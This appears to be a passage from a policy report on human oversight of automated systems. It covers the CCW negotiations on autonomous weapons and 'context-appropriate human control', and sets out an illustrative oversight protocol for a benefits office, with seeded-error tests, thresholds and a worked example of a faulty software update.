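| Singapore's framework | Government agency, with feedback from companies | No | At checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Checks that oversight stays effective | Yes, but the office chooses how |
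| FSB practices | Financial authorities, with input from firms and vendors | No | At risk-based triggers that the firm sets | Assessment of overseers, override patterns, signs of rubber-stamping | Override patterns easily; effectiveness only with known correct answers |
| IOSCO toolkit | Securities regulators | No | Describes four levels without prescribing one | Overseers' capability, knowledge and accountability | Partly, through records and tests of skill |
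| UK guidance | Data protection regulator | The guidance no, the law behind it yes | No general rule, but decisions without meaningful involvement need safeguards | Active review, authority, and reasons for accepting or rejecting | Participation yes, errors caught no |
| UN Global Dialogue | Co-Chairs' summary, which governments didn't negotiate | No | Not specified | None in the four areas of convergence | No |
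| UNESCO assessment | UN agency | No | Depends on the answers and the context | Descriptions of safeguards and likely effects | Not unless the office adds a test |

None of these documents requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch a given share of errors. UK law is the only binding one, and its test is whether a person was meaningfully involved. A caseworker can be thoroughly involved and still miss most of the errors. The FSB comes closest with its advice to assess whether overseers are effective. To do this properly, a bank would need to test them on cases with known answers, but it could claim to have followed the advice by just counting how often they override the system.

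## Negotiating human control of autonomous weapons

Governments negotiated the UN-backed text on human control of autonomous weapons, unlike the summary of the UN's civilian dialogue. They adopted the text by consensus in September 2026, after three years of drafting. It isn't binding, but its drafts are a good guide to which safeguards governments were willing to write down and which they gave up to reach agreement.

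An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Once someone activates it, its sensors search for whatever fits a target profile, such as the outline and radar signal of a tank. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. A drone whose pilot chooses every target isn't autonomous in this sense, however advanced it is.

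People can control an autonomous weapon in advance by deciding where to send it, for how long and against which targets. A benefits office would do something similar if it approved a category of claims on Monday and let its software pay every claim in that category until Friday. Much of the dispute over human control is about whether decisions made in advance are enough.

### Agreement by consensus

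The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over. The group works by consensus, so any of the Convention's 128 parties can block a text.

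Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the Convention. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but the consensus rule prevents a majority from adopting anything on its own. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other organisations, accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. The rule's one advantage is that Russia and the United States have both accepted anything the group adopts, whereas a strict treaty would not restrict them if they didn't join.

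Consensus can remove detail from a text. For example, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, deleted a paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, and he thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have. He explains the decision in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is an automatic transcript and not an official record.

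### How the wording changed

Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* reports that in 2019 the group added a guiding principle that interaction between people and these weapons should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law, in particular international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). Under the principle, the "quality and extent" of the interaction depends on factors including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon system as a whole, but the amount needed in a given case isn't specified. For example, a system that defends a warship against missiles on the open sea might need less human involvement than one that searches a town for vehicles.

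Campaigners want "meaningful human control". The coalition Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that people can't meaningfully control, as well as those that target people. "Meaningful" is as hard to define here as in rules on civilian oversight, but it at least rules out control that exists only on paper.

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), instead uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had earlier asked governments whether this phrase allows people to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects and engages a target. If it does, a commander could comply by setting the limits of a mission in advance, without supervising the weapon afterwards. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports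 that a few observers wanted the text to require that people always keep control of a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets.

The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) requires "control and human judgement". The word order matters to some people because "human" now directly precedes only "judgement", so a strict reader might conclude that software could do some of the controlling. In a Human Rights Watch statement three days earlier, Bonnie Docherty had urged governments to link "human" to both words. Greece also preferred the earlier wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new phrase because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. If Greece is right, the new order changes little. The removal of an adjective from the phrase may matter more, because there is no longer any indication of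 how good the control has to be.

Governments can therefore accept the same phrase and mean different things by it. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch welcomes the same report for affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. The two readings are compatible because the phrase requires control without specifying how much.

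### What the drafts asked of states

The December 2025 draft went well beyond a general phrase. It said that states should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself;
- ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention;
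- ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- test it in realistic simulations, train its operators, give them understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias.

Most of the first four points were still in the draft at the start of the final week. Docherty's statement of 1 September lists the chain of command, the operational limits, the ability to deactivate the weapon and a rule that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, the chair said the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and includes measures for doing so. The rule on mission parameters evidently survived in some form. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still insisting that the rule doesn't prevent a weapon from navigating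 or protecting itself within parameters a person has already authorised.

Even the detailed draft left a lot open to interpretation. Observers objected to the word "significantly", because it allows a weapon to make smaller changes by itself. Small changes can add up. If a weapon increased its search radius by 5% ten times, it would search an area more than two and a half times as large as the one its commander approved. By September the chair preferred "material" to terms such as "substantially", which he considered ambiguous, but a commander may not find "material" much clearer. Some observers also complained that the draft recommended legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them.

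### What governments took out

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons. It also narrows its legal scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, and drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames some governments, including those of Russia and the United States, for demanding changes that weakened widely supported provisions.

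Some of the deletions would make control harder to exercise or check. If designers leave out a way to stop a weapon, a commander can't add one in the field. Without traceability, investigators may not be able to tell whether a wrong strike came from a bad target profile, a faulty sensor or an operator's mistake.

Some of these words posed a serious drafting problem. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate pointed out that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, and said that a weapon needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That standard is sensible, but deleting the words doesn't add it to the text.

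A smaller change may do as much damage to oversight. The December draft called for operators and the chain of command to have appropriate guidance and training, so that they understood a weapon's limits and likely effects. On 3 September the chair changed a related passage to say that these things "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. His later summary of the adopted report uses the same wording. A state could meet that standard by writing a manual that no operator has read. The benefits office could likewise claim that its caseworkers can understand the software because the supplier's instructions are available.

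Understanding is indeed hard to guarantee, but it isn't especially hard to test.

### Why governments disagree

Austria wants binding rules because it fears that countries will otherwise interpret the law differently. It also argues that the technology is moving too fast for more open-ended discussion. The campaigners also worry about unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. Stop Killer Robots calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control, a concern consistent with the evidence from civilian settings.

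The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two limits that the July 2026 draft lacked. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which it requests in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, for example on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

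The other limit would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. If, for example, the chance of such a change were 5% in each hour, a weapon sent to attack the bus would have about a 14% chance of attacking a protected vehicle after three hours, even if the commander's decision was correct when she made it. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object. This difference is a strong argument for making the permitted duration depend on the type of target.

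Russia sees no convincing case for additional restrictions because, it says, existing law already applies in full. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It argues that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm of war. The United States also opposes a new binding instrument because it considers existing law sufficient.

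Russia's claim about reducing harm could be true of some weapons, but a government that makes this claim should test it by comparing the number of civilians harmed in strikes by the autonomous weapon with the number harmed in strikes by people on similar targets. It should also count the harm from missions a commander wouldn't have ordered without the weapon, since a more precise weapon can still do more harm in total if armies use it more often.

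Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and doesn't want to accept that treaty's duties indirectly, so it reads each "must" in the report as a reminder of whatever law already binds the state in question. It also says the group's work shouldn't become the basis for a binding treaty, and that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data.

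### The Review Conference

The Convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report, and finished early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss broadcasting.

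The expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remains open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution the previous month that called for negotiating an instrument.

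The members who insisted on "develop" instead of "negotiate" avoided committing themselves to a treaty, although the group will draft and argue over text under either word. If the group continues to decide by consensus, any of those members can still refuse a binding protocol in 2028.

### Which measures could anyone check?

A military could test several of the measures in the drafts much as an office tests its reviewers. None of the indicators below comes from the negotiations.

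| Measure in the drafts | Possible indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | Share of missions within the limits; time between the last human check and each strike | A limit can be so wide that no mission breaks it |
| Only a human changes mission parameters | A log of every change and who approved it | Depends on which changes count as "material" |
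| Ability to deactivate the weapon | Share of simulated emergencies in which the operator stops the strike | Real operators may lose contact with the weapon |
| Operators' understanding of likely effects | Share of simulated strikes that they predicted beforehand | Easy scenarios raise the score |
| Measures against automation bias | Share of planted wrong targets that operators reject | Applies only if an operator sees the target before the strike |
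| Responsible chain of command | Records of who assessed the mission and with what information | A signature doesn't show that anyone made an assessment |

The time available for a decision is one of the easiest aspects of human control to measure. Suppose a weapon alerts its operator 15 seconds before it strikes, and in simulations she needs 25 seconds on average to look at the image, recognise a mistake and press stop. She will usually be too late, even though the stop button works. The problem gets worse if she oversees several weapons. If ten weapons each find a target every five minutes, she gets two alerts a minute, which leaves her an average of 30 seconds for each even if she never looks away. This would count as control under a rule that she must be "able to deactivate" the weapon, unless the rule also specified how much time she needs.

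To test whether a commander can anticipate a weapon's effects, an examiner could show her a simulated valley with 50 objects and ask her to mark those the weapon will attack. Suppose it attacks ten, of which she marked seven, and she also marked six that it did not attack. Three of the strikes would then have surprised her. The examiner has to count both kinds of mistake, because a commander who marked all 50 objects would never be surprised. Repeating the test after a software update or the addition of a new sensor could show whether the change had made the weapon harder to predict. The test measures something more specific than situation awareness, because a commander may know where every vehicle is and still not know which ones the weapon will attack.

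Governments would still have to decide which results on these tests are good enough. The December draft requires those responsible to be able to anticipate the effects "adequately". It doesn't specify whether anticipating seven strikes in ten would be adequate, and that presumably depends on whether the other three hit empty trucks or ambulances.

### Secrecy and definitions

A military, unlike a benefits office, has good reasons not to let an outside auditor read its files. If it published how long its operators need to stop a strike, or which objects confuse its sensors, an enemy could use the information. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange their practices on legal reviews voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. After a strike, outsiders would need the weapon's logs, which the state under suspicion usually holds, to learn whether a person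 chose the target. Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in an individual attack.

Governments also have to agree on what to count as human control. Suppose two states use identical weapons that choose their own targets after launch. One counts a person's decision to launch as control and reports that people controlled every strike. The other counts only strikes in which a person approved the target, and reports that people controlled none.

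The group made some progress on the related question of which weapons count as autonomous. Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A state therefore can't exempt a weapon by describing its autonomous mode as secondary. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have identified, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. A missile sent against a column of tanks that an officer has located would probably fall outside the definition, while one sent to find any tank in a valley would fall within it. But this is a working definition, and the report leaves room to change it or exclude certain systems later.

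Shared tests might get around some of the secrecy. During the September session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran workshops in which delegates discussed realistic scenarios for using autonomous weapons, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Governments could agree on similar simulated missions, run them with their own operators and weapons, and report only how many strikes the operators predicted and how many wrong strikes they stopped. Other countries couldn't verify the scores, and a government could rehearse the missions beforehand. But a government that ran the tests honestly would find out whether its own commanders control the weapons they launch.

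## Writing an oversight protocol

An oversight protocol is a written procedure that specifies who oversees what, with which information and powers, and how the organisation checks the result. It has to specify who checks the safeguards and what happens if one fails. The negotiators' drafts on autonomous weapons listed safeguards but mostly left both points open.

### The template by Gaube and colleagues

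Gaube and colleagues provide a documentation template that an office can use as a starting point.

| Part | Fields | Examples of what to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Task layer | Task, AI system, people, organisation | Goals and risks, the system's known failures, how much discretion its users have |
| Oversight layer | Oversight task, technology, personnel, organisation | Warning tools and how they could fail, overseers' authority, thresholds for acting, escalation paths |
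| Oversight process | Monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene | Signals, how often to check them, rules for deciding, kinds of intervention |

Users fill in the oversight layer and the process separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. They may change or skip fields that don't suit their case.

Teams of coauthors applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and reading head scans. In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore gets a tool that monitors sound quality and transcription errors, and she can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. Technicians watch for shifts in the scores of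 different groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair.

The completed form shows how a bad microphone can lead to an applicant's rejection, so the manager knows where to look. But it doesn't include how many transcription errors should make her ignore a score. All the overseers act at their own discretion. The form lists large numbers of applicants and limited time as factors that could hide problems, but it sets no minimum time per applicant.

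Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could use the template and found that it clarified responsibilities. They didn't measure whether people caught more errors afterwards, and nobody appears to have tested how such a template affects outcomes. The protocol below is also untested, although some of its clauses come from exam marking, disability claims and airport security.

### A protocol for the benefits office

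The office receives 1,200 recommendations a day, 360 of them refusals, and a proper review takes 4 minutes on average. All the numbers in the protocol are illustrative, and a real office would have to replace them with its own.

> Clause 1 (harms). This protocol exists to prevent wrongful refusals, wrongful grants and unequal treatment of similar claims. The office counts a wrongful refusal as ten times as harmful as a wrongful grant.

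An office that doesn't name the harms will probably measure whatever is easiest to measure, such as money saved. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) classifies welfare systems partly by who bears the losses from their errors. Recipients lose through suspended benefits, recovered payments and penalties, while the state loses through excess spending. With the weight of ten, every later calculation includes the claimant's loss.

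> Clause 2 (roles and powers). Caseworkers may reject any recommendation without asking permission. An analyst looks for patterns across claims. A duty officer, who doesn't report to the manager responsible for the backlog, may pause any type of recommendation. Only the head of the office may end or narrow a pause, and must do so in writing. An auditor from outside the office runs the tests.

During a pause, caseworkers decide the affected claims without the software. The pause lasts until someone ends it, because a pause that expired automatically would restart faulty software whenever the head of the office was away. Sterz and colleagues read the AI Act's provisions on overriding and stopping a system as requiring both causal power and self-control. The duty officer therefore needs a working control and enough independence to use it.

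> Clause 3 (claims reviewed). A caseworker reviews every recommendation before it takes effect. If too few caseworkers are at work, the office may let grants take effect without review, but caseworkers must still review a random one in four grants and every refusal.

With this exception, eight reviewers could cover the most harmful errors on a bad day. The random quarter would show whether wrongful grants were increasing. Unless the claimant misled it, the office shouldn't reclaim money it paid on an unread recommendation, because that would make the claimant pay for the office's staff shortage.

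> Clause 4 (what the reviewer sees). The screen shows the recommendation beside the documents that support or contradict it. For 60 randomly chosen claims a day, the caseworker decides before seeing the recommendation.

The 60 claims keep caseworkers in practice and show how well they decide alone. The experiment with trainee teachers would support having caseworkers judge many more claims first, but each claim takes about 15 minutes.

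> Clause 5 (time). The rota allows an average of at least 4 minutes of review per claim. Nobody reviews for more than an hour without a ten-minute break.

The duty falls on whoever writes the rota, because a minimum time for each claim would only lead caseworkers to leave files open. Airport security has a similar rule. Under an EU regulation quoted in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre, cabin baggage screeners must normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. Nobody knows whether 20 minutes, an hour or two hours suits benefit files. The office can find out by comparing how many seeded errors caseworkers catch early and late in a session.

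> Clause 6 (escalation). A caseworker may send any claim to a specialist, and the claim still counts towards her finished work. The decision is put on hold, any benefit already in payment continues, and the specialist answers her within two working days.

Without the deadline, a long queue would discourage caseworkers from escalating claims when they have doubts. Not counting escalated claims as work would also discourage them.

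> Clause 7 (records). For every recommended refusal, whether she confirms or rejects it, the caseworker enters one line naming the document on which she based her decision. The system stores this line with the time, the software version and the documents she opened. Nobody can edit an entry, and corrections appear as new entries.

The UK Home Office uses a tool that recommends immigration actions, including deportations. According to Privacy International, a campaign group, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Representatives of affected people, quoted in Privacy International's announcement of its complaint to the regulator, the ICO, say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving a reason. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. That removes one pressure on officials,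 but if only rejections require an explanation, officials in a hurry still save time by accepting.

Together, clauses 4 and 7 add about 17 hours of work a day, so the office needs 21 reviewers at work instead of 17.

> Clause 8 (testing). Each quarter, the auditor places 400 wrongful refusals among real files, along with some wrongful grants that she scores separately. She reports the results by type of claim and software version. Experienced colleagues recheck 200 recommendations that caseworkers rejected. Before any change to the model, its data or the screen goes live, the auditor repeats the test in a copy of the system.

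Exam boards in England already do something similar. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), senior examiners agree the right marks for some answers, and most boards mix these "seeds" at random into the work of examiners who mark on screen. An examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop for retraining, and the board may check and correct her earlier marking. Some systems also require her to mark a few seeds correctly each time she logs on (Ofqual, 2018). An answer worth 8 marks might have a tolerance of one mark either way, because competent examiners can differ. The office could similarly accept small differences in the amount of a benefit.

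The exam boards act on individual examiners, but the office should act on the software and the working conditions. Each of its 20 or so caseworkers would see only about 20 seeded errors a quarter, which is too few to judge any one of them fairly.

The recheck should cover evidence as well as results. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), for which state agencies decide disability claims, counts a case as an error if a necessary medical document is missing, even when the document wouldn't have changed the decision. SSA's *Performance accuracy standard* therefore sets separate targets of 97% on this measure and 99% for correct decisions. The recheck should also record when a caseworker correctly refuses a claim without looking at the payslip, because the decision was right only by luck.

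> Clause 9 (appeals). Every refusal letter says that software made a recommendation, names the document on which the refusal was based, and explains how to appeal by telephone, in writing or in person. A different person decides the appeal without seeing the recommendation. If an appeal reveals a fault that affected other people, the office reopens their claims without waiting for them to appeal.

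Many people who lose a benefit never appeal, so an appeal has to help others as well as the person who brings it. Hiding the software's recommendation from the reviewer gives the claimant a second judgement that the software hasn't influenced.

### Indicators, thresholds and responses

| Indicator | Data source | Frequency | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on seeded wrongful refusals | Test files | Quarterly and before updates | Lower bound below 50% | Duty officer pauses refusal recommendations; analyst finds the cause; office rechecks past refusals |
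| False-alarm rate on recommended refusals | Recheck of 200 rejections | Quarterly | Above 9% | Analyst looks for a misleading screen or an unclear rule |
| Override rate on recommended refusals | Case log | Weekly | A third above or below last quarter's average | Colleagues recheck a sample; no action against staff |
| Review time available per claim | Rota and number of claims | Daily | Below 4 minutes | Manager adds staff, holds claims or applies the exception in clause 3 |
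| Refusal rate by group | Case log | Monthly | One group's rate up by a fifth | Analyst compares 100 of its files with similar ones |
| Time to stop outgoing letters | Drill with test files | Quarterly | Over 15 minutes, or any letter escapes | No automatic sending until the control works |

To derive the 50% threshold, the office compares reviewed recommendations with its alternative, which is caseworkers deciding alone. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong, and reviewers reject 4% of the sound ones. With a hit rate of H, the loss is 500 × (1 − H) from wrongful refusals plus 38 from wrongful grants. Suppose also that caseworkers who decide the same claims without the software wrongly refuse 22 people and wrongly grant 68 claims, a loss of 220 + 68 = 288. The two arrangements are equally harmful when

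500 × (1 − H) + 38 = 288

which gives H = 0.5. Below that, claimants would be better off if the caseworkers worked alone. The 9% limit on false alarms comes from the same comparison. At a hit rate of 60%, the loss reaches 288 when reviewers reject about 9% of sound refusals.

Delay could justify a lower threshold. If a pause made people wait longer, and the office counted the waiting as 50 units of harm per 1,000 claims, the threshold would fall to 40%. Comparing review with sending every refusal unread would lower it further, to a hit rate of 8%, but hardly anyone would defend that as a standard.

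The rule uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, so the office pauses unless it has good evidence that the hit rate is above 50%. With 400 seeded errors, reviewers have to catch at least 220. A team with a true hit rate of 60% would catch fewer than that by chance in about 2% of quarters, or somewhat more often if several caseworkers see the same files. With only 200 errors, the same team would fall short in about one quarter in six, and the office would soon stop taking the rule seriously.

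### A quarter in which the override rate stays the same

From January to March, caseworkers caught 240 of the 400 seeded errors. From April to June, they caught 180. The table applies these results to real claims, assuming real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones.

| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 1,125 | 1,125 |
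| Wrong ones that caseworkers rejected | 675 (60%) | 506 (45%) |
| Sound ones that caseworkers rejected | 855 (4.0%) | 1,024 (4.8%) |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Wrongful refusals sent | 450 | 619 |

Caseworkers rejected 1,530 recommendations in each quarter, so the case log shows nothing unusual. But 169 more people were wrongfully refused. The confidence interval for the new hit rate is 40% to 50%, so the duty officer pauses all refusal recommendations on the day the result arrives.

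The analyst first checks the test, because harder files or a change in the law could also have lowered the score. The files are of the same kinds as before, the answers are still right, and the rota still allowed 4 minutes per claim. But the analyst finds in the log that a new software version was in use from 23 April. Caseworkers caught 60 of the 100 errors they saw before that date and 120 of the 300 they saw afterwards.

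She then sorts the 300 errors by type of claim. Caseworkers caught 15 of the 120 involving irregular earnings, compared with 24 of 40 before the update. They caught 105 of the other 180. She opens one of the irregular-earnings files and finds that the new screen has replaced the payslips with a monthly average, which hides the months in which a claimant earned almost nothing. The screen also prints "income sources differ" on many sound refusals, which explains why caseworkers rejected more sound refusals.

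The head of the office can now narrow the pause to claims with irregular earnings, because the lower bound for the others is 51%. Narrowing the pause makes it feasible, because deciding the 60 daily refusals that involve irregular earnings by hand would take two or three more caseworkers, while deciding all 360 would take 14.

The supplier restores the payslips and removes the notice. Before the recommendations resume, the auditor tests the caseworkers in a copy of the system, using 100 wrongful refusals of this type mixed with about 730 sound refusals to match the real error rate. The caseworkers need 56 hours to review these files and must catch at least 60 of the errors to pass. A team that catches 60% of errors on average would fail nearly half the time, so the auditor may prefer to use 200 errors, which would take twice as long.

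The office also has to help the people it has already refused. It sent up to 2,800 refusals to people with irregular earnings after 23 April, and about 300 of those were probably wrongful. Caseworkers would need about 700 hours to decide the claims again without the software. They would find only about 170 of the wrongful refusals if, as in the calculation above, they still refuse 22 of every 50 people whom the software wrongly refused. Asking the claimants for more evidence should uncover some of the rest.

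Telling caseworkers to be more careful would have achieved little, since the payslips weren't on the screen. An override quota would have been worse, because caseworkers were already rejecting sound refusals more often than before. The office needs to change its procedure. The supplier had described the update as a new layout, so nobody ran the test that clause 8 requires. From now on, the auditor must sign off every version before it goes live.

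### How protocols fail

A threshold is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it and can do so quickly enough. The SSA sets a minimum of 90.6% for its state agencies, and under its *Standards of performance*, a state that falls below the threshold can lose the work. Lesser measures come first. According to SSA's *DDS Quality Performance Support* (2025), one bad quarter may lead to a request for an action plan, and two in a row lead to mandatory support.

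Formal action is harder to trigger. Under SSA's *Action we will take* (1991), a state has to miss two of three thresholds, including accuracy, for two consecutive quarters before it receives formal notice and up to 12 months of support. SSA's *Notice of right to hearing on proposed finding of substantial failure* then adds a three-month adjustment period and requires two more quarters of poor performance. A state could perform badly for more than two years before the SSA proposed to find that it had failed. This patience is reasonable because a state agency needs time to retrain its staff, and replacing the agency would also take time. The benefits office doesn't have these reasons to wait, because it can switch off a recommendation the same day.

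The office could still lack the money. If it has never planned where 14 more caseworkers would come from, the duty officer will be under great pressure not to order a full pause. The protocol should name the extra caseworkers, perhaps former caseworkers now in other departments, and the head of the office should sign the cost estimate before the software goes live.

Problems with records can be harder to notice. Suppose an inspector announces a visit, and caseworkers spend a week adding reasons to old refusals. The file then contains a plausible justification for every decision, but no evidence that anyone had it in mind at the time. Time stamps show when caseworkers added their reasons, and the office needs a similar record of its own decisions. Before the first test, it should set its thresholds and decide how heavily to weigh each type of error. If it later changes either, it should keep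 the old version.

Test results also go out of date. A hit rate measured on one version of the software may not hold for the next, as the lost payslips showed, yet the office may go on quoting it in its annual report. Langer and colleagues leave open whether to retest after every update or change of staff. AESIA asks for special attention when a new release changes the data or the model. In the air traffic control example by Gaube and colleagues, a change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it. The office can't test every minor fix for weeks, but it can run a short test whenever a change affects what the software recommends or what the caseworker sees. It might also retest when 25% of its reviewers have joined since the last test.

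### When human review isn't enough

Sometimes no reviewer can make a use of the software acceptable. The clearest case is when the hit rate stays below the threshold even after the office has fixed the screen, given reviewers more time and retrained its staff. The office should then stop using the software for those claims, because removing only the reviewers would let even more wrongful refusals go out.

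An office can sometimes tell without a test that human oversight won't work. If nothing in the file could reveal an error, and caseworkers have no time to call the claimant or her employer, careful reading won't help. Oversight will also fail if the harm comes before anyone can step in, or if the office can't pay for the reviewers its protocol requires. An office that needs 21 reviewers but has money for only 8 shouldn't adopt the protocol.

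Passing the test at the 50% threshold shows only that reviewed software does no more harm than caseworkers alone. Even in the good quarter from January to March, the office sent 450 wrongful refusals. It should therefore also decide before launch how many families it is prepared to refuse wrongly in a quarter. If reviewed software and caseworkers alone both exceed that limit, the fault may lie in the benefit rules or the evidence the office collects, and better oversight of the software won't correct it.

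Some objections don't concern errors. If a court or parliament decides that software may not weigh a person's nationality, weighing it is still unlawful even if a reviewer catches 95% of the mistakes.

The office could give up on human review for one use and still keep the software. It could let the software recommend grants only and leave every other claim to a caseworker, who would decide without a recommendation. With the figures above, that would take about 31 caseworkers at work each day, not counting the extra tasks in clauses 4 and 7, compared with 17 who only review. If the minister finds 31 too expensive, she can compare that cost with the harm to the people the cheaper arrangement would wrongly refuse.
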